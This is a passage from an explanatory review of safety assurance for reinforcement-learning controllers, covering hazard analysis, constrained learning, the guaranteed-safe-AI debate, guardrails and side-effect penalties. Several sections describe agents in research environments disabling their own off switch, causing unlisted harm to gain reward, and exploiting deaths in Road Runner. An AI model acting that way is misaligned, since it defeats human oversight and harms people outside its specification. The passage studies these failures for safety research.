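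*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing assurance method for supervised learning, and follows an example through development. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, from the scope of the safety argument to deployment, and developers return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. It assumes that the safety requirements of the whole system are correct and requires evidence for this elsewhere in the safety case.

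In one example, researchers simulate a vehicle carrying goods to a destination past an obstacle and several unsafe zones. They use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and conclude that spending a total of about 20 time steps in those zones during the mission could put the goods at substantial risk. They therefore limit the vehicle to 20 steps there. They also require it to reach its destination at least 60 per cent of the time. The reward function subtracts 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

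This formula no longer includes the limit of 20 steps. The twenty-first step carries the same penalty as the first, and the vehicle can trade 100 steps in the zones against one collision. The developers don't apply the limit to each trial in the tests either. They compare it with the average time in the zones, which was 15.94 steps over 1,000 trials, and an average can hide a minority of much longer stays.

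A separate verification team then tested the vehicle, and its results show the value of independent testing. In 500 random trials, 60.8 per cent of missions succeeded, with an average of 15.51 steps in the zones. In 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, 57.6 per cent succeeded and the average rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails two of its requirements when it starts close to the obstacle and that the developers should revisit their plans. The success rates are all close enough to 60 per cent that chance could explain whether they fall above or below it, but the time in the zones is a clear failure that did not show up in the random trials.

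Translation can also go wrong in small ways. The team wrote formal properties to check on a simplified model of the vehicle, but the published version swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, the first property requires a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results clearly use the intended meaning, but a learning algorithm given the printed formula could not detect the error.

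AMLAS-RL is guidance from researchers at the University of York, and a formal standard would carry more weight with a regulator. According to *Machine Learning in Production*, a course at Carnegie Mellon University, most safety standards were not designed for machine learning, except UL 4600, which covers autonomous products. The course also teaches that a well-documented process can still produce an unsafe system.

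### How much work, and how much gets missed?

The RL-STPA, DeepSTPA and AMLAS-RL papers all include worked examples, but none reports how many hours the analysis took. The available figures come from other systems.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, estimates that training an STPA analyst takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, claims that methods built on her approach are orders of magnitude less expensive than older ones, but she invented them. STPA was the slowest method in a controlled experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner. They divided 21 students into three teams of seven, and each team analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each.

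| Method | Share of the safety requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, though only about 10 per cent more per minute than FMEA. A team of seven working for 116 minutes puts in 13.5 hours of work in total, and this was for a small, well-documented system. Sessions were limited to two hours, so the STPA teams may have run out of time before finding everything. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and experts might work faster with any of the methods.

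Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first share "recall", but the three averages add up to exactly 100 per cent, so each is a method's share of everything the teams reported. These shares don't measure completeness, because they would not change if all the teams missed the same hazard.

Comparing lists from independent teams would give a better estimate of how many hazards have been missed. If one team lists 20 hazards, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists, the first team has found two thirds of what the second found. If the first team has found the same share of all hazards, there are about 30, and the two teams together have found 25. This estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

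*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes comparing independent analysts' results as one way to assess whether STPA is repeatable, but leaves that study to others. It notes that the control structure, on which the rest of STPA depends, varies with the perspective of the person who draws it. None of the papers on learned controllers makes such a comparison either, so it is unknown how closely two teams analyzing the same policy would agree.

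Medicine has better data, though mostly on FMEA, and agreement between raters is poor. In the British radiotherapy study, individual scores for severity, likelihood or detection differed by more than 5 points for 17 of 34 failures. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, staff at two institutions rated 87 possible failures of another radiation treatment. The highest risk priority number each rater gave ranged from 90 to 420. A designer who took the size of a penalty from a single expert could therefore get a very different agent by asking a different expert.

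Discussion resolves some disagreements about scores, but not all. The British team agreed on its scores in a meeting, where it also removed two failures from the list and added four. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, specialists from several institutions still disagreed on some scores after discussion, especially on how easily a check would detect a failure. They also revised their list after a literature review turned up concerns they had missed.

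Time also limits hazard analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month study of hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics for analysis. They completed eight and dropped seven because the participants had no time.

The clearest evidence of missed hazards comes from *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, which examined how two hospital teams analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Neither team listed omitted doses, the failure that staff most often reported to the hospital trust's incident database, even though the process was familiar and the team members were experienced. The teams' scores also did not correlate significantly with the database.

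In *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019), engineers who used STPA on vehicles that coordinate with one another found it well suited to the task, but judged that the completeness of the analysis depended on the participants' expertise and imagination. People have made the same criticism of the older methods. The hospital could at least check its teams' lists against a database of past incidents, whereas the designers of a new learned controller have no such record until it has been in use for some time.

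## What is guaranteed, and what fails when a hazard is missing?

A safety guarantee can be mathematically sound even if the hazard analysis behind it missed something. It then covers less than the system's owner may think. Let $H$ be the set of states that are truly harmful and $\Phi$ the set that the designers listed. A run that reaches a harmful state reaches either a listed one or an unlisted one, so

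$$P(\text{reach }H)\ \le\ P(\text{reach }\Phi)+P(\text{reach }H\setminus\Phi)$$

where $H\setminus\Phi$ contains the harmful states that are missing from the list.

Methods that use constraints bound only the probability of reaching $\Phi$. Geibel and Wysotzki try to keep it below a threshold $\omega$, and a valid energy function keeps it at zero. Neither limits the probability of reaching $H\setminus\Phi$, so a robot with a proven crash risk of zero could still do some unlisted harm on every trip. Longer training doesn't help, because no signal in the data marks those states. Senczyszyn and colleagues similarly consider shields, which override dangerous actions, effective for known hazards but weak against behaviour the designers didn't anticipate.

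Designers can miss fewer hazards by listing more states as hazardous. Listing every state would cover all the harmful ones, but the robot could then never leave its depot.

### How a tighter limit can increase harm

Suppose the delivery robot's long route runs through a hospital corridor. On one trip in five, the robot knocks over medical equipment there but still delivers its parcel. Neither the reward nor the cost signal records the accident.

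| Choice of route | Crash (listed) | Equipment knocked over (unlisted) | Any harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Long | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Short on 40% of trips, long on 60% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

As far as the robot can tell, the long route still returns 6 every time, so every risk measure gives the same scores as before. A robot that maximises the average return takes the short route and does harm on one trip in twenty. Robots that use the worst case, the 10 per cent CVaR, the 10 per cent EVaR or entropic risk at $\beta=0.01$ all take the long route and do harm on one trip in five, four times as often. With any crash limit below 0.05, a robot that must pick a single route also takes the long one.

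If the robot may alternate between routes, the limit sets the mixture. A robot that maximises its average return under a limit $\omega$ of up to 0.05 takes the short route on a fraction $\omega/0.05$ of its trips. The probability of some harm on a trip is then

$$0.05\cdot\frac{\omega}{0.05}+0.2\Big(1-\frac{\omega}{0.05}\Big)=0.2-3\omega$$

Each percentage point the owner takes off the crash limit therefore adds three percentage points of harm, while the crash rate, the only figure the owner sees, keeps falling.

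These figures count accidents but don't measure how bad they are. If a crash is more than four times as bad as a typical accident in the corridor, the long route is still the better choice, but the robot would have chosen it without making that comparison.

The same thing can happen wherever an agent has several ways to earn reward. A tighter limit rules out some policies, and the agent chooses the highest-scoring one that remains, regardless of unlisted harm. When the same behaviour causes both listed and unlisted harm, as driving too fast often does, a tighter limit reduces both. But if the agent can reduce listed harm by causing more unlisted harm, the limit pushes it to do so. Total harm then rises if the agent adds more unlisted risk than it removes in listed risk.

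Action filters have the same weakness. If a car's energy function includes parked vehicles but not cyclists, the filter may steer around a parked van and into the cycle lane, because that is the smallest change the rule permits. *The Specification Trap* (2025), which is about giving AI systems human values, argues more generally that a closed specification marks out a fixed region, which optimisation can escape. It attributes the problem to specifications staying fixed, and argues for keeping them open to revision.

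### Experiments that hide a hazard

Researchers have deliberately omitted hazards from the reward to test how agents behave. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small environments, each with a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures whether the agent behaved as the designers intended. The paper calls a task a specification problem when the two differ. Two deep reinforcement-learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, did not solve the environments satisfactorily.

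In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the direct path to a goal on a 6 by 6 grid. The agent can push the box straight down into a corner, where nobody can ever retrieve it, or take a detour and push it sideways. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses this grid and four others, gives the scores:

| Route | Reward the agent sees | Hidden score |
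|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take the detour | 43 | 43 |

The agent gains two points by doing damage that the designers value at ten. Risk aversion doesn't change its choice, because the return from each route is certain. The worst case, CVaR and entropic risk are therefore all 45 for one route and 43 for the other, whatever the setting. A cost limit wouldn't help either, because neither route incurs a recorded cost. The agent would change its choice if trapping the box carried any visible penalty above 2.

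In another of the grids, risk aversion could make the agent less safe. A tile on the agent's path has a 50 per cent chance of freezing it for the rest of the run, representing a human operator switching it off. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the tile. Without an interruption, the direct path takes 8 steps and returns 42, while the path via the button takes 12 steps and returns 38. The safe policy accepts the risk of interruption and leaves the button alone. In this grid the hidden score equals the visible one, so neither marks the button as a hazard.

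Pressing the button gives a certain return of 38. If a frozen run returns 0, the direct path averages 21, so an agent that maximises its average return presses the button. If the chance of a freeze is lowered to 5 per cent, the direct path averages 39.9, and the same agent leaves the button alone. But the direct path's 10 per cent CVaR is 21, so an agent that optimises CVaR presses the button and disables its own off switch, because it treats human intervention as just another source of bad returns.

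*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the same kind of damage in a larger setting, SafeLife, a grid world in which patterns of living cells change by themselves. The agent earns reward for reaching a goal and can destroy cells in its way. The reward does not depend on green cells, and the agent trained on it destroyed them. Since the patterns would have changed anyway, the researchers measured the Wasserstein distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the one that would have developed without the agent.

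In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the agent never sees the true reward, which is 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. The side effect is pushing a box into a corner in one grid and bumping into a human in another. An agent that collects 1 at the goal and causes the side effect once has a true score of −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get for doing neither.

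In all of these side-effect tests, the researchers knew which hazard they had removed, so they could measure the unlisted harm exactly, which the owner of a real system can't do. The tests show that ordinary agents will do unlisted harm when it saves them a few steps, but not how often real hazard definitions leave out something important. The agents also didn't face a limit on another, listed hazard, so the tests are not direct evidence for the exchange of harms in the two-route example.

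### What else has to be right

Even with a complete list, the bound on the probability of reaching $\Phi$ depends on several other inputs.

The agent must be able to detect the hazard. In Geibel and Wysotzki's feed tank, an overflow is more likely if the controller has kept the outflow at zero since the start of a run. A controller that remembers its own actions can infer this, but one that has only the current time step will underestimate the risk. Late information can also cause a failure. In the energy-function example, a car travelling at 10 m/s must start braking 11 m from an obstacle. If its distance sensor lags by a fifth of a second, the true gap is only 9 m when the sensor reads 11 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s even though the filter applied its rule correctly to the sensor readings.

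A safety threshold must match the harm it is meant to prevent. Zhao and colleagues call the choice of a safe set straightforward in most scenarios. For their circular robots and obstacles, the minimum distance between the centres must be at least the sum of the two radii. If the designers allow a radius of 0.3 m each for the robot and a pedestrian, the minimum is 0.6 m. A person in a wheelchair, with a combined radius of 0.6 m, would touch the robot at 0.9 m, but the energy function would still classify that state as safe. Bragg and Habli warn that too strict a cost mechanism removes much of the benefit of learning, and that too lax a one can increase the risk significantly.

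A guarantee can also fail because its model is inaccurate, as with the filter that assumes dry-road braking on a wet road. Even small errors can matter, because they accumulate. Suppose a simulator gives the wrong next state once in a thousand steps. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9 per cent. If each error hides a crash, a policy with an estimated risk of 0.01 has a true risk of almost 0.06. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm accepts a learned neural network in place of a simulator, and its proof then applies to the network's predictions.

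Test conditions must resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a robot crashes on 1 per cent of daytime trips and 10 per cent of night trips. If nine tenths of the tests take place by day, the measured risk is 1.9 per cent and the robot meets a limit of 2 per cent. If customers then order half their parcels at night, the risk rises to 5.5 per cent, even though the robot and its policy have not changed.

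Finally, the risk estimate has to look far enough ahead. Geibel and Wysotzki sometimes discount the risk so that learning converges:

$$\rho_\gamma^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r_t\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big]\ \le\ \rho^\pi(s)$$

The values $\bar r_t$ are never negative, so discounting can only lower their total. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that is certain to enter an error state at step 22 has a discounted risk of $0.9^{22}$, about 0.098, and would satisfy a limit of 0.1. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest keeping two estimates, a discounted one for learning and an undiscounted one for checking whether the policy exceeds the limit. In their grid world, this produced the same policy as before. Using both estimates fixes the problem as long as the agent's runs last long enough for the danger to appear.

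### Do risk measures avoid the need for a list?

To some extent, an agent that uses CVaR or entropic risk needs no list of hazards, and its designer never writes down a set of error states. An agent that optimises its return avoids whatever lowers that return, including things that nobody foresaw. If potholes delay the robot, it learns to go around them even if nobody listed them. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, error states carry no explicit penalty, but entering one ends the run, so the agent must avoid them to collect the reward at the goal.

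That protection covers only hazards that interfere with the task. An accident in the corridor doesn't delay the parcel, so the designers have to add a penalty for it. If they subtract $x$ for each accident, the long route returns $6-x$ on one trip in five, and its 10 per cent CVaR is also $6-x$. The robot switches back to the short route, which has a CVaR of −20, once $x$ exceeds 26. Under the worst-case measure, it switches back once $x$ exceeds 56.

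Setting a penalty for a hazard is another way of defining it. This demands more of designers than listing the hazard, because they must choose a number as well as identify the hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues observe that the reward function implicitly defines all of an agent's objectives, including safety.

Another version of the reply accounts for uncertainty about the model by using a worst-case score over a set of models, but that score is a guarantee only if the true model is in the set. A robot that is unsure whether it crashes on 1 or 9 per cent of short trips can prepare for both, but neither model includes an accident in the corridor. Adding models with different accident rates wouldn't help on its own, because the long route would still have a return of 6 under every model as long as the accident carries no penalty.

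### The dispute over written specifications

AI safety researchers disagree about how much to trust a guarantee of this kind. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. These methods combine a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the system's outputs against both. The filter on the car has the same structure on a small scale.

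Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong. A written specification at least makes those assumptions explicit, so that different people can audit and improve them. Developers today mostly test for unsafe behaviour and patch what they find, but they can't test every input or future environment. She thinks AI in safety-critical uses should meet standards as rigorous as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices.

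She also argues that the world model can be useful without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. For extra protection, a monitor can compare the system's observations with the model's predictions and switch to a conservative backup policy when they don't match. If there is a backup policy, the verifier only has to check that the system will stay recoverable over the next few steps.

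In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend that effort on direct threat modelling. In a reply to Ammann, he complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but switch to current and near-future AI, which works with natural language, to explain why it matters. He adds that monitoring for anomalies would be pointless with a real guarantee.

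The guarantee holds only if the model is correct. A monitor can catch some of the cases where it isn't by checking observations against the model's predictions, but it can check only the quantities that the model predicts. If a hospital robot's model has no variable for medical equipment, its observations in a corridor will match the predictions on every trip, and the monitor will not detect the omission.

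Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that bugs would not make its onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the landing or a fault in the computer's hardware. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

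A commenter on Dickson's post comes closest to addressing the problem of the missing hazard. The commenter distinguishes proving that a program behaves as its author wants, which is hard but possible, from proving that it harms nothing else. The commenter asks how one could prove that a series of ordinary requests from a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Such a proof would first have to encode every way the rest of the world could be harmed.

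Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that can be verified. For a machine that synthesises DNA, he suggests a list of permitted sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The machine would refuse everything else, including dangerous sequences that a list of hazards might have missed. It would also refuse harmless sequences until someone reviewed them.

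A permitted list is the defenders' strongest answer, but it depends on what the reviewers check. If inspectors checked the delivery robot's routes only for crash risks, they would approve the hospital corridor. Ammann's example has the same limitation. She proposes to certify that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against the proteins on the surface of human cells. This would reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious test. But it checks only for infection, so a sequence that is dangerous in some other way could pass.

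Several recent papers try to answer parts of this question with theorems. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a guardrail as a program that decides whether a computer may run another program. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. The paper proves that no guardrail can be both, because it could then decide whether any given program is dangerous, and a lemma in the paper shows that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what programs do. The paper also proves that no finite blacklist is sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs and some will always be missing from the list.

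The result on blacklists doesn't carry over directly to robots, because a blacklist entry is a single program, whereas a formula such as "closer than 0.25 m" covers infinitely many states. The theorems also don't rule out a guardrail that is sound but blocks too much, which is what Omohundro proposes. Such a guardrail has to reject some safe programs, which is the limit stated in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) uses a related result to recommend verifying individual instances of behaviour instead of trying to certify all acceptable behaviour in advance. Action filters already work in roughly that way. All of these results take the definition of "dangerous" or "compliant" as given, but the robot in the corridor fails because that definition is wrong.

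The two sides are closer on scope than their titles suggest. Ammann says guaranteed safe AI suits domains with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety seems intractable. The critics mostly accept that formal proofs are useful for software. The two sides still disagree about everything in between, including robots that share streets and corridors with people.

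The comparison with aviation is weaker than it looks because a new learned controller has no comparable accident record yet. Aircraft designers can work from explicit rules partly because investigators have studied decades of accidents and added what earlier rules missed.

The main funded attempt to make such guarantees practical is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers, but it has changed direction. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that AI had progressed faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from machine-learning work into tools for formal modelling and proof, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists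 the original project as cancelled. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity.

The revised thesis agrees with the critics that the remaining weakness lies in the specifications and the assumptions around them. It says that as AI systems take over finding proofs, trust depends on these, so people must audit them carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that draw out what stakeholders know but haven't written down, and that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions. An audit is more likely to catch a wrong value than a missing hazard. Anyone who reads the robot's specification can question a crash penalty of 50, but only someone who knows that the long route passes through a hospital is likely to notice that the specification has no entry for medical equipment.

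## Can an agent avoid hazards that nobody listed?

People's behaviour can reveal hazards that the delivery robot's specification leaves out. Porters walk round the medical equipment in the hospital corridor, and a nurse who saw the robot heading for it would stop the robot. Some researchers use such behaviour to replace part of the written list of hazards. Others penalise change in general, or make the agent cautious wherever its designers' instructions may not apply. These methods shorten the list, but each requires something else in its place, and some of these substitutes are as hard to get right as the list.

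### Learning constraints from demonstrations

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers what a person is avoiding from the way they do a task. The learner knows the reward and has recordings of an expert, and it looks for a rule that would explain why the expert passed up some of that reward. Dexter Scobee and Shankar Sastry published an early version in 2020, which picks the constraints that make the recorded behaviour most likely. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a formulation equivalent to

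$$\max_\pi J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le J(\pi_E,c)\ \text{ for every } c\in\mathcal{C}$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $J(\pi,r)$ and $J(\pi,c)$ are the reward and the cost that a policy collects, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of candidate constraints. The learner wants the most reward it can get without breaking any candidate constraint more than the expert does. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy under its current guess at the constraint, then changes the guess to mark the states that this policy visits and the expert doesn't.

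Suppose a porter can deliver parcels by a short route, which returns 7 on average, a corridor, which returns 6, or a ward, which returns 8. The porter always takes the short route. The learner tries the ward first and marks it as forbidden because the porter never goes there. It then takes the short route, as the porter does, and the algorithm stops. It has learned nothing about the corridor, because the porter lost no reward by avoiding it. A robot that is given this constraint and optimises the 10 per cent CVaR will still drive down the corridor, because the CVaR there is 6, compared with −20 on the short route.

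Recordings of other errands would help. If the porter took an even slower path when the short route was closed, the learner could infer that something was wrong with the corridor. But the learner could also infer too much, since the recordings would be the same whether the porter avoided the ward because of the smell or because of the patients.

According to *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), existing methods may need many demonstrations, so its learner requests the ones it expects to be most informative. The paper tests this on a simulated unicycle and quadcopter and on a physical seven-joint robot arm. *ILCL* (2025) extends the approach to logical constraints on how events unfold over time, such as a rule that the robot must ring before it enters.

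Demonstrations of safe behaviour contain no examples of what goes wrong. Two 2026 papers address this problem: *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, and Papadopoulos and Vouros's *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. The second paper's algorithm, SafeQIL, gives each action a value that combines expected reward with an estimate of how safe the state is. An agent that stays very close to the demonstrations is safe but may earn little reward, while one that strays from them to earn more may take unsafe steps. Papadopoulos and Vouros try to balance reward and safety, so they don't promise that the learned policy will always obey the hidden constraint.

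### A person who blocks dangerous actions

An overseer can also intervene while the agent learns. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a person blocks catastrophic actions, and a program stores each blocked state-action pair so that it can later block the same pair itself. The stored list is enough only if there are few such pairs. Most environments have infinitely many, so the program has to generalise to pairs it has never seen.

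*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) trained a neural network to block catastrophic actions without giving the algorithm a written definition of catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a person watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent tried an action the person judged catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The network, called the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and took over for the rest of training.

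The researchers decided beforehand what the overseer would block: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still played well. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

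Road Runner was harder because a player can die in many ways, and because the agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating an easy level. An early Blocker worked for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a position presumably unlike any in the Blocker's training data. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. At the lower rate, the agent would still die about a thousand times in ten million frames.

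Agents that received a huge penalty for each catastrophe, but were not blocked from causing one, never stopped causing them. In Pong, a trained agent still attempted about 12 catastrophes per thousand episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both its learning and the randomness in its actions, which suggests that the network kept gradually forgetting the penalty and relearning it. Protection therefore has to continue after the agent appears to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

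The main obstacle is the overseer's time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would have a $\rho$ of about 100,000, and the same lesson would take 110 days. So the safer the agent is to begin with, the longer a person has to watch it. The researchers expected that a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, would take at least a year.

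A person could also prevent all the catastrophes in these tests at the last moment. An overseer who sees the robot a metre from a ventilator can stop it. If the harm shows up an hour later, or in a room the overseer can't see, the overseer sees nothing to block.

People can instead judge recorded runs afterwards, and a model can learn a cost function from their judgements. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri did this in 2024 with labels for whole stretches of behaviour. Every state in a stretch labelled unsafe counts as unsafe at first, and states that also appear in safe stretches gradually lose the label. To reduce the number of labels needed, they ask mainly about runs that visit unfamiliar states. Developers of language models train similar cost models on text. The method works even if the reviewer is slow, but somebody has to see the harm in the recording and recognise it, and a reviewer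 who checks only whether the parcel arrived would label the corridor safe.

### Searches that start from a given measure of harm

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, looked for a way to stop the violations that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian still cause in Safety Gym with a cost limit of zero. Lowering the limit to −1 made CPO safe but greatly reduced its reward, and it made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian. A cost for every step towards a hazard helped PPO-Lagrangian, but CPO again earned little reward. The researchers tried other cost formulas by hand, found none good enough, and decided to automate the search.

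AutoCost adds a second cost $c_{\theta}$ to the given cost $c$ and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that lead to the fewest violations:

$$\min_\theta J(\pi_\theta,c)\quad\text{where } \pi_\theta \text{ is the best policy under the combined cost } c+c_\theta$$

The search began with 50 random cost functions, each a tiny neural network with 41 parameters. It trained two agents with each function, one with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian, then kept the best tenth of the functions and changed them at random to make the next 50. The search ran for seven stages, or about 700 training runs.

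The winning function adds a cost just around each hazard, creating a learned safety margin that works somewhat like the energy functions used in safe control. With it, both algorithms reached zero violations at the end of training on the original task, on three others with different goals and obstacles, and with a car-like robot. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian did, because CPO never learned to walk usefully. Agents earned less reward with the extra cost than without it. A hand-tuned margin three times the usual size was equally safe, but agents using it earned even less.

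These tasks were fairly easy by later standards. On the harder *Safety Gymnasium* tasks that Wagner and colleagues used in 2025, none of the methods they trained eliminated violations.

AutoCost finds a better way to avoid a hazard that the designers have already defined. It ranks candidate cost functions by the original cost. When He and colleagues removed that cost and trained agents on the evolved one alone, violations returned, though fewer than with the original cost alone. The designers also limited the evolved function to sensors related to the constraint. A candidate that happened to penalise driving near medical equipment would rank no higher for it, and might even be discarded, because once more than a tenth of candidates reach zero recorded violations, the search keeps those with the highest reward.

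*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures instead of costs. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A second agent controls the disturbances, such as sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvres, and learns to make the system fail in the most likely way:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

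Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance at step $t$. If a drone crashes after either one gust with a 1 in 1,000 chance or three sensor dropouts with a 1 in 20 chance each, the sum is −6.9 for the gust and −9.0 for the dropouts, so the search reports the gust first. The search takes far fewer runs than trying every combination of disturbances.

The search can find sequences of events that no engineer would have thought of, but they all end in the failure that the engineers defined. For aircraft, that failure was a near collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If the delivery company defines failure as a crash, the search will find new ways to crash, but a trip that topples a ventilator will count as a success.

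### Penalties for side effects

Another idea is to penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires, without saying which changes are bad. *Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures the options that the agent has closed off. Let $s$ be the current state and $s'$ a baseline state, for example the one that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is

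$$d(s,s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\{0,\ \mathrm{Reach}(s',x)-\mathrm{Reach}(s,x)\}$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}(s,x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. (A softer version also counts how long it takes.)

Suppose the corridor contains a ventilator and a paper cup, and the robot can knock over either but can't pick anything up. The two objects have four possible arrangements. If the robot knocks over the ventilator, it can no longer reach the two arrangements in which the ventilator is standing, so the penalty is one half. The penalty for knocking over the cup is the same. The designers could give more weight to states with a standing ventilator, but that would amount to listing the ventilator hazard in advance.

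The penalty may not even change the robot's route. A crash that disables the robot closes off almost every state, so its penalty is about 1, twice the penalty for damaging the equipment. If the robot subtracts $w$ times the penalty from its return, the worst tenth of corridor trips scores $6-w/2$. The worst tenth of trips on the short route, half of them crashes, scores $-20-w/2$. The corridor stays 26 points ahead whatever the weight.

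The baseline also affects the robot's incentives. If the robot compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to stop a cleaner from throwing away an old trolley, because it could no longer reach any state that contains the trolley. If it compares the world with one in which it never left the depot, it may deliver a parcel, collect the reward and then carry the parcel back to undo the change. Krakovna and colleagues recommended a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes both incentives but assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If a robot is already rolling towards a ventilator, it will hit the ventilator whether it continues or does nothing, so the comparison shows no difference.

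*Attainable utility preservation*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. The penalty is the average change in how well the agent could pursue them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ for goal $i$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty counts gains in value as well as losses, so an agent that disables its own off switch can be penalized for becoming more capable. The goals don't have to be sensible. Turner and colleagues reported in 2020 that in SafeLife, a grid world of living cells, one randomly generated goal was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many, but not all, side effects.

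That is encouraging because nobody told the agent to protect green cells, but it could observe them. If the robot's state doesn't record whether the ventilator is standing, toppling it doesn't change which recorded states the robot can reach or the value of any goal defined on those states.

### Treating the reward as evidence

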